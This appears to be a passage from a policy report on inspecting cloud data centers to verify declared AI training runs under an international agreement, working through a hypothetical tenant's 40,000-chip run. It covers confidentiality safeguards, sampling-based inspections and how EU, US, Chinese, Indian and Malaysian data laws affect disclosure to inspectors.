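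Dispute procedures protect states better than companies. The director-general of the OPCW investigates suspected leaks, can discipline staff and can waive their legal immunity in serious cases. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organization, though none appears to have come before it. The OPCW is not liable for what its staff leak. US law partly fills this gap by letting companies seek compensation from the US government for losses that an inspection causes. The IAEA's standard agreements send many disputes with states to arbitration.

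International inspection bodies have had confidentiality breaches. In 2012, hackers took data from an old IAEA server and published experts' contact details. Journalists regularly obtain the agency's confidential reports on Iran. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian officers trying to break into the OPCW's network, and in 2020 an OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had mishandled confidential information about an investigation in Syria. The most damaging precedent is from the 1990s, when the United States used a United Nations inspection mission in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. No competitor is known to have obtained a company's trade secrets in any of these cases, but a company that lost its secrets this way might never find out.

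Chemical and nuclear practices for protecting secrets during inspections transfer only partly to data centers. A cloth can hide a reactor's shape, but it would hide almost nothing of value on T's servers because T's secrets are in files. Controlling access to those files therefore matters much more than controlling what inspectors see. An inspector with a copy of the weights has the whole product, which is far more than the one number an inspector might remember from glimpsing a pressure gauge.

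### Reporting in bands

Companies can protect some numbers by reporting them as ranges. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large civilian markets, declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention give a plant's output in ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year. T could similarly report that its run used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Competitors would learn that T had crossed the treaty threshold, but not by exactly how much.

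The band is too wide for matching declarations, because it is consistent with a utilization anywhere from 32% to 96%. The national authority therefore needs the exact figure, but it can send treaty partners the band instead. Frequent updates would also undermine confidentiality. If the authority reported the band for T's running total every day, treaty partners could work out T's pace almost exactly from the day it entered the new band, day 73.

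### Analysis in a jointly secured cluster

Rounding can't protect code or weights, which inspectors may need to rerun part of a job. One answer is to analyze T's files on a small cluster that both sides guard and that outputs only a "yes" or "no". The fingerprinting design by Cankaya and colleagues relies on a secure cluster of this kind. The design's device also controls when it sends each fingerprint to the inspectors, so that nobody can hide a message in the timing.

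Inspectors have used simpler versions of this idea. The OPCW's analytical instruments have a mode that shows inspectors whether a sample contains listed chemicals without revealing what else is in it. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that would measure plutonium from weapons and show only a red or green light, but they never put it into use. Each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with it, and an AI cluster would raise the same problem with far more complicated hardware. Baker and colleagues include small clusters that both sides can physically secure in their list of what still has to be built.

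Even yes-or-no answers leak information if inspectors can ask unlimited questions. Asking whether the model has more than 500 billion parameters halves the range of possible sizes, and ten well-chosen questions narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance. Twenty yes-or-no answers would carry at most 20 bits of information, while T's weights contain 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model this way as long as the cluster worked as designed.

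### When the operator can't see the job

Confidential computing keeps T's job unreadable to the operator, which is valuable if the operator is Google or SpaceX and T is a rival. It also makes the weights harder to steal, so an authority concerned about theft should want T to use it.

But confidential computing removes some of the operator's own evidence. Nvidia's H100 disables its performance counters in its full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is processing. Without them, the operator can't measure utilization and has only its estimate from chip-hours, which isn't enough to tell whether T crossed the declaration threshold. The operator therefore can't responsibly verify T's declaration, and a law that held it liable for missing a lie would push it to ban confidential computing.

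The solution is for T to prove facts about the job. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, providers could offer confidential computing that lets customers prove detailed properties of a job without revealing the rest. T's chips would certify which program ran, when it ran, and how many operations it performed, and T would send the certificates to the authority. The operator would confirm only that the serial numbers on the certificates match the chips it rented to T, a check that reveals nothing about the model.

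T also has to account for chips that produce no certificate, because it could otherwise run a secret job on them. A simple rule is to count every uncertified chip as if it had run at peak speed. Suppose T had certificates for 38,000 chips, showing 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The other 2,000 could have added at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so T would still be below the threshold. If 10,000 chips were uncertified, they could have added up to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and T would have to declare.

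This arrangement moves the burden of proof from the operator to the tenant, and it depends on certificates that current hardware may not secure well enough for rival states. Until hardware can, a law could require tenants above the trigger either to leave the counters readable or to use confidential mode and let inspectors rerun parts of the job. An operator that enforces this requirement should not be considered deliberately ignorant for offering confidential computing.

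### Inspecting T's 40,000 chips

Suppose that on day 60 of T's run, a treaty partner doubts T's declaration. The inspectors need to know whether T's 40,000 chips are doing the declared job and whether T is secretly using any of the other 60,000 on the campus. Most of the steps below need only existing equipment, but the reruns need the jointly secured cluster.

The operator prepares a plan of the campus that marks T's racks and replaces other customers' names with codes. At eight chips per server, T has 5,000 servers and the other customers have 7,500. Protecting the other customers' confidentiality is much easier if the operator already keeps large tenants in separate halls or rows, because inspectors can then visit T without walking past anyone else's servers. The national authority rejects any inspector who recently worked for a rival developer. T hands over fingerprints of every copy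 of the model it has saved, which stops it from rewriting the run's history after it learns what the inspectors want to see.

On the first day, the inspectors leave their phones at the gate and follow an agreed route. They choose 100 of T's servers at random. The operator reads the serial numbers from the labels or the management system, and the inspectors compare them with the manufacturer's records. No server has to stop running. If 5% of T's servers differed from what the operator had declared, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

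The inspectors then draw 60 of the other 7,500 servers by their codes. An official from the national authority opens the customer files and confirms that a real customer, unrelated to T, is paying for each one. The foreign inspectors watch the draw but don't see the customers' names. If T were secretly using a tenth of those servers, this check would detect it 99.8% of the time. This works only if the inspectors trust the official, so rival states might prefer an auditor from a third country. An unrelated customer, such as a bank, would not have to do anything, and its jobs would keep running.

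Inspectors monitoring the data that leaves T's servers should avoid a tap at the edge of the campus, because it would fingerprint every tenant's traffic, and even fingerprints reveal how much data passes and when. Cankaya and colleagues note that taps can also be placed between the edge and the machines. Tapping only the links that serve T alone would exclude the other tenants' traffic, but this works only if inspectors trace the cables and find no other way out of T's racks.

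The inspectors pick ten six-minute stretches of the run at random to rerun. T sends the code, data and saved copies for those stretches to the secured cluster while its own training continues. The reruns take 40,000 chip-hours, or 40 hours on 1,000 similar chips, which fits within the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention normally allows for a challenge inspection. Rerunning ten stretches would expose T about 89% of the time if it had falsified a fifth of its run, but only 40% of the time if it had falsified a twentieth. Rerunning twenty would raise those figures to 99% and 64%, but it would take 80 hours and leave only four for the rest of the inspection.

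The cluster checks whether the reruns matched T's saved copies and whether T's declared rate of computation was accurate to within 30%. T and the operator may read the draft report and ask the inspectors to remove secrets irrelevant to these checks, but they can't change the findings.

A "no" could result from fraud or from a faulty chip that spoiled one stretch, so T should get a second draw. If that fails too, experts cleared by both governments would read T's code in a guarded room on the campus, and a refusal would count against T. The authority could then order the operator to cut off T's servers, which the operator can do without affecting the other 7,500.

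## Customer data under privacy and localization laws

The inspection of Tenant T's 40,000 chips rested on the assumption that the companies could lawfully open customer files and hand over code and training data. In many countries, one or both companies might have broken the law by doing so, even with T's full consent. Whether it is legal depends on what the information is, who receives it and where the companies keep it.

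### Metadata and content

Laws on government access usually protect a customer's files more strongly than records about the customer, a division that roughly matches the one between customer content and service metadata. Heim and colleagues sort the information involved into five groups: customer details, billing records, cluster-level measurements, server-level measurements, and the workload itself. Only the workload, meaning T's code, data and training settings, is clearly content, and operators typically can't keep or inspect it.

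T's identity and chip-hours are metadata, which can include personal data (information about an identifiable person). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so it does not protect T's registered name. But T's customer file probably also contains the name of the engineer who opened the account, a copy of an owner's passport, and the internet addresses employees logged in from. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that even a changing internet address can be personal data if the company holding it has a legal way to find out whose it is.

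Usage records can also reveal content. If T names a job "Leeds hospital scans, attempt 7", the operator's log reveals a client and the kind of data that client supplied. Heim and colleagues warn in a footnote that some technical measurements could also expose details of a customer's data.

An authority can avoid most of these problems by asking for very little data. To add up T's computing, it needs only a company identifier, the number and type of chips, and two dates. The operator can supply these without the engineer's name or the job's label. A law requiring "all account records" would create a privacy dispute over information the authority doesn't need.

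### The European Union

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. T is normally the controller of any personal data in its training set, and the operator is T's processor, so the operator generally has to follow T's instructions about the training set. The operator is the controller of its own customer files and can answer questions about them itself.

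Disclosing personal data requires a legal basis, such as an obligation under EU or national law. Ireland could create one by requiring operators to report large tenants to an Irish authority. Without such a law, an operator has less freedom to share the data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), from the board of EU privacy regulators, explain that a company can't rely on its own "legitimate interest" to stockpile personal data for law enforcement if the data has nothing to do with its business. An operator needs billing records for its own business, but it would need a statute to keep two years of employees' login addresses for an AI authority.

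To give customer data to a foreign authority, the operator needs both a legal basis and a separate ground for sending the data out of the EU. The authority's request itself provides neither. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a non-EU court or authority is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The EDPB applies the article to any official request, whatever the authority calls it. A processor that receives such a request must tell the controller without undue delay, unless EU or national law forbids this on important public-interest grounds. If a foreign inspector asked the operator for T's training data in confidence, the operator would therefore normally have to tell T.

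The GDPR allows some transfers without an agreement or other safeguards, for example for important reasons of public interest. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly and says they mainly cover occasional transfers. Transferring data from a single inspection might qualify, but sending monthly reports on every large tenant almost certainly wouldn't.

Model weights, code and chip counts often contain no personal data. Article 32 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, sets a similar rule for such non-personal data. A foreign order to a cloud provider is enforceable only under an international agreement. If there is no agreement and compliance could conflict with EU or national law, such as trade secret law, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and give reasons, and allows a court to review the provider's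 objection and consider interests that EU law protects.

The provider can ask a national body whether the order meets these conditions. If the body doesn't answer within a month, the provider may refuse the order. A month is a third of T's run, so a challenge inspection couldn't wait that long. When disclosure is lawful, the provider may supply only the minimum amount of data. It must tell the customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

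Weights can fall under the GDPR because a model can memorize parts of its training data. The EU's privacy regulators concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. T might have to test whether someone could extract names or conversations from its model before treating a saved copy as non-personal data.

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on operators to monitor the information customers store or to actively seek signs of illegal activity. A duty to examine every tenant's files for banned training code would clearly break this rule, but counting chips and issuing bills does not. Workload classifiers are less clear, because they don't read files, but an operator that ran one on every customer to find illegal training would arguably be seeking signs of illegal activity. A duty to answer questions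 about one tenant whose declaration is inconsistent is much less likely to break the rule, since the Act allows monitoring in specific cases.

Under Article 10 of the same Act, an official order about a particular customer may demand only information that the provider has already collected to provide its service. T's identity and chip-hours would normally qualify, but a new measurement of T's utilization might not.

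The EU may soon amend some of these laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for data in which codes replace names, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so the GDPR's current text still applied.

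Operators could already limit the personal data they share with inspectors by replacing customer names with codes. The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the people it describes. Inspectors who receive a campus plan with coded customer names may therefore hold no personal data, although the operator still does because it has the key.

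### The United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that offer computing or storage to the public can disclose. An operator may not voluntarily give customer records to a US federal, state or local authority, except in cases such as customer consent or an emergency. With a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, the authority can get a customer's name, means of payment, and length and type of service. More detailed usage records require a court order, and customer content in practice requires a warrant.

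The act defines "governmental entity" to include only American bodies, so it doesn't stop an operator from giving customer records to a foreign government. Under the act, an operator in Virginia could voluntarily give records of T's chip-hours to a French inspector but not to the US Commerce Department. Other laws and T's contract might still forbid giving them to the inspector. Congress could remove this inconsistency by requiring operators to report large tenants to the national authority.

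The act protects content against foreign governments as well as American ones. Most of the case law concerns emails and messages, so it is less clear whether model weights are the "contents" of a communication. A cautious operator would treat them as contents.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data that it controls, wherever the data is stored. The Act settled a dispute that began when Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. If T rented from Amazon in Dublin, a US warrant could require Amazon to produce T's files, but under Article 48 the warrant alone would not be enough to justify the transfer.

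The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American providers. The agreements with Britain and Australia cover serious crime and require each order to target a specific person, account or device. Neither would let authorities require routine declarations of every large training run. They might help authorities investigate a hidden run afterward if both countries had made such a run a serious crime.

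### China

Distinguishing metadata from content helps little under China's Data Security Law. Article 36 forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The law defines data as any record of information, so it covers invoices as well as trained models. An organization that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious.

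Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information. Its penalties for serious violations are much higher, at up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

Both articles require the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so an AI agreement could give them a reason to approve. The articles don't make clear whether international inspectors count as a foreign "law enforcement" body, and a company at risk of a fine would probably assume that they do. The agreement should therefore specify whether they count.

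China's own authorities have much broader access. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police or security services need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Heim and colleagues also cite the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens and companies to assist intelligence work if directed. They see a similar problem in the United States, where the government used its foreign intelligence powers to obtain data on at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A tenant therefore has reason to worry if an agreement puts more of its records within either government's reach.

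### Indian payment data

India has one of the strictest localization rules, though it covers only payment data. In April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store full payment details only on systems in India. It later explained that they may process a domestic payment abroad, but must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. In 2021, it barred American Express and Mastercard from taking on new customers in India because they hadn't complied. It lifted both bans in 2022.

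India's payment-data rule doesn't cover tenant T's name or chip-hours. But if T trained a fraud detector on Indian payment data, it couldn't leave that data in a foreign data center for 90 days. The Reserve Bank of India can examine the data in India, and its guidance allows companies to share payment data with a foreign regulator if the Bank approves.

The table shows what an operator could hand over under these laws as they stand, without an AI agreement.

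| Law | Who asks | T's identity | T's chip-hours | T's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National authority | Yes, on a lawful order | Yes, on a lawful order | Only under a specific legal power |
| EU | Foreign inspector | Company name, usually; employees' names need a legal basis and a ground for transfer | Yes, if no EU or national law forbids it | Only under an agreement or limited exceptions |
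| US | National authority | With a subpoena or T's consent | Basic records with a subpoena; detailed logs with a court order | With a warrant or T's consent |
| US | Foreign inspector | The Stored Communications Act allows it | The Stored Communications Act allows it | With T's consent, or under a CLOUD Act agreement |
| China | National authority | Yes, under a lawful demand | Yes, under a lawful demand | Yes, under a lawful demand |
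| China | Foreign inspector | Only with state approval | Only with state approval | Only with state approval |
| India's payment rule | National authority | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, to the Reserve Bank |
| India's payment rule | Foreign inspector | Not covered | Not covered | Only with the Reserve Bank's approval |

### A Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia

Suppose T is a Singapore company whose parent is in Shenzhen. It rents 40,000 chips from a Singapore operator with a campus in Johor, Malaysia. T's affiliate in Dublin runs a translation app, and T's training set includes conversations from three million European users. Malaysia has joined an AI agreement and passed a law to carry it out. At least five sets of rules apply.

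| Rules | Why they apply | What they affect |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's AI law and Personal Data Protection Act | The chips and the training set are in Johor | All three kinds of information |
| Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act | The operator keeps its customer files in Singapore | Personal details in those files |
| GDPR | The Dublin affiliate collected the conversations | The training set, and possibly the weights |
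| China's two data laws | The parent keeps code and training logs in Shenzhen | Anything stored in China |
| US export rule of November 2026 | T's parent has its headquarters in China | Whether T may use the chips at all |

The Stored Communications Act probably doesn't apply, because the operator does no business in the United States, and the Data Act probably doesn't either, because T stores nothing in an EU data center. If the operator were American, the CLOUD Act would apply as well.

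The Malaysian authority first asks who T is. The operator can easily provide T's registered name and parent company. Singapore's act largely exempts business contact details, such as an account manager's name and work email address. The passport of T's owner is more sensitive, and a Malaysian order doesn't automatically permit its disclosure under Singapore law. The Malaysian law should therefore require the operator to keep a copy of the necessary identity records at its Malaysian branch.

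T's chip-hours are even easier to share, because they describe a company's use of machines in Malaysia and none of the privacy laws in this case restricts them. Malaysia can pass the total to foreign inspectors, subject to the agreement's confidentiality rules.

Then the inspectors ask for some of the training set to rerun part of the job. Malaysia's act permits disclosures that a law requires, so T can comply in Johor. The conflict is with EU law. The EU has not recognized Malaysia's privacy law as adequate, so the Dublin affiliate probably sent the conversations under the EU's standard contract clauses. These clauses require T to tell the affiliate about a government request, challenge it if there are good grounds, and hand over as little as possible. If Malaysian law gave inspectors unlimited access, the affiliate might have to stop sending data to Johor. The Irish regulator can fine the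 affiliate but can't forbid a Malaysian inspection.

T's ordinary work could cause the same problem before any inspector arrives. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because employees in China could remotely view European users' data without sufficient protection. TikTok appealed. T's engineers in Shenzhen would need similar access to manage a training set in Johor, so T should solve the problem before it trains the model.

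Finally, the inspectors ask for the training logs and the original code, which are in Shenzhen. Malaysian law requires T to produce them, but Article 36 bars T's parent from sending them to a foreign law enforcement body without approval. If China has joined the agreement, approval might take a few days. If it hasn't, the parent can refuse and cite a real legal prohibition, and the inspectors can't tell whether it is also hiding something.

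### A legal basis in the treaty

The most direct remedy is a clause in the agreement that authorizes the disclosures. The EDPB accepts that an international agreement can supply both the legal basis and the ground for transfer that EU law requires. To do so, the agreement must contain enforceable rights for the people concerned, limits on passing the data on, extra protection for sensitive data, and independent supervision and redress. These safeguards can also be in a separate binding instrument.

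The agreement's disclosure clause has to list the records that operators must supply. If it only says that states will "cooperate", a company may have no legal obligation to cite as grounds for supplying them. A separate, stricter clause could cover training data.

It also matters whether inspectors request data from the operator or from its government. The EDPB knows of few agreements that let a foreign authority send requests directly to a private company. Where a treaty provides only for cooperation between governments, the EDPB tells companies to refer foreign requests to their own authorities. An AI agreement could route requests through governments, as the Chemical Weapons Convention largely does. The operator would then answer only to its national authority under national law, and that authority would be responsible for sending any data abroad.

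Even a well-written clause doesn't automatically change domestic law. Malaysia and Singapore would generally each have to pass a law before it took effect there. In the United States, courts can apply some treaties directly, while others need an act of Congress. An AI agreement would need an act of Congress in either case to amend the Stored Communications Act and set penalties.

Constitutions are a harder limit, because an ordinary law can't override them. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data because parts of it violated fundamental rights, and the two sides had to negotiate a new one. A privacy activist also persuaded the court to strike down two decisions that let companies send data to the United States, one before the Canada ruling and one in 2020. Heim and colleagues cite both failures as a warning that privacy can obstruct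 oversight even between close partners.

A US Supreme Court case from 2015 is closer to T's situation. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The court struck down the requirement because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. An operator's customer list resembles a guest register, so a US law should let operators challenge a demand quickly. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires officials to get a warrant if a company refuses an inspection.

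A state that loses such a case is still bound by the treaty. Negotiators should therefore have constitutional lawyers check the inspection rules before signing, and should allow enough time for a court to approve a warrant.

### Reporting through the home state

Operators could instead report to the tenant's home government, as Heim and colleagues suggest for close allies. The United States could require some information in return. For example, Germany could receive an American operator's records on a German tenant under German law and send the United States only the total.

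In the Johor case, T's home state could be Singapore, where it is registered, or China, where its parent is based. Reporting to Singapore would be legally simple but would reveal little, because Singapore has no power over the files in Shenzhen. China has that power, and Article 36 wouldn't stop Chinese authorities from collecting the logs.

This kind of reporting is more useful for obtaining files than for checking them, because a home government may be helping its company hide a run. China could collect T's logs from Shenzhen and send them to the inspectors, who could compare them with the chip-hours the operator reported in Malaysia. The operator should never send T's training data to Beijing as part of this process, because that would be a new transfer of the Europeans' conversations.

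### Analysis on site

If inspectors analyze T's data on the campus, nothing has to leave Malaysia. This satisfies many localization rules, but some privacy laws restrict access as well as export. The EDPB applies Article 48 to "every possible way" of making personal data accessible to a foreign authority. If the campus were in Dublin, a foreign inspector who read users' conversations on a screen there would have accessed them, even without taking a copy.

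Rerunning the job in the jointly secured cluster is safer, because the cluster's "yes" or "no" answers contain nothing about any of the three million users. T would still need a legal basis for using their conversations this way, but could show much more easily that the intrusion was small.

T could also remove the problem by replacing names and account numbers in the conversations with codes before training. The rerun would then work just as well. T couldn't wait until the inspection to make the replacements, because the rerun's results would no longer match the saved copies. Large tenants therefore have a good reason to plan for inspection when they assemble their data.

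Confidential computing also offers some protection against the host government. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments can't compel an operator to hand over the sensitive parts of a job it can't read. Inspectors would then need the tenant's cooperation to see anything beyond metadata.

### Consent in the rental contract

An operator could rent large numbers of chips only to tenants that agree in advance to inspection. The contract would let the operator report the tenant's identity and chip-hours. It would also require the tenant to supply its code and data when asked, and let the operator suspend the tenant if it refused. A tenant that signed could not then claim that the operator had broken a promise of secrecy. The contract would also fit the Stored Communications Act, which allows disclosure with the customer's consent.

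Consent works badly under the GDPR. Tenant T can't consent on behalf of the three million people whose conversations it holds. According to the EDPB, even those people's own consent would usually be unsuitable where an authority is exercising official powers. A contract also can't replace the state approval that Chinese law requires.

Governments and companies already use contracts and licenses to obtain inspection rights abroad. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) examines four American AI deals in the Persian Gulf. Licenses for chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were expected to require logging, auditability and US inspection rights. A separate agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 includes financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft doesn't have to rely on Emirati courts. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter.

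Chavez also warns that a host country's sovereignty over the buildings may ultimately override American influence. If Malaysia refused to admit inspectors, an arbitrator in London could award the operator money but couldn't make Malaysia let them in. Contracts are most useful for making tenants prepare evidence. T's contract could require a complete copy of the code, training data and logs to stay in Johor, so that inspectors wouldn't have to request files from Shenzhen. T's parent would have to comply with China's rules on exporting data and technology before the run started, when a delay would leave T without access to its chips but wouldn't deprive the inspectors of evidence.

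### Where localization helps inspectors

Localization laws can make an inspection easier, although they usually hinder sharing data across borders. The Reserve Bank of India gave "unfettered supervisory access" as a reason for its payment rule. If the evidence must be kept in one country, inspectors know where to go, and a single court can order the company to produce it. Without such a rule, T could move its logs to another region in minutes, and the authority might spend months asking a foreign government for help.

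An AI agreement could borrow this idea by requiring each large tenant to store the evidence for a run at the site of the chips, or elsewhere in the same country, for perhaps two years. It would not need to restrict where companies keep other data. The storage cost would be modest. For a model with one trillion parameters, a saved copy from which training can resume may take up about 14 terabytes. If T saved one every hour for 90 days, it would need about 30,000 terabytes. At a hypothetical $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $600,000, or less than 0.4% of T's $173 million bill.

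The rule should allow tenants to keep copies in other countries. A ban on foreign copies, like India's, would leave the only evidence in a country whose government might want to destroy or alter it. It would also conflict with the needs of a tenant that trains one model in three countries.

A data location rule also does not show where the computing happens. A tenant could keep its files in Johor and send them in small pieces to chips in another country. Inspectors would still need the operator's allocation records to find the chips.

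Authorities in the EU can sometimes get access to data without localization. A 2018 regulation generally forbids member states to require companies to keep non-personal data within their borders. In return, a company can't refuse to give an authority data it is legally entitled to just because the data is in another member state. This works because the member states share courts and procedures for helping each other, and the United States, China and Malaysia don't. Between rival states, it would be wiser to keep the evidence beside the chips and give the inspectors a fingerprint of each file as T creates it. The inspectors would then notice if the host government changed a file, though it could still destroy one.
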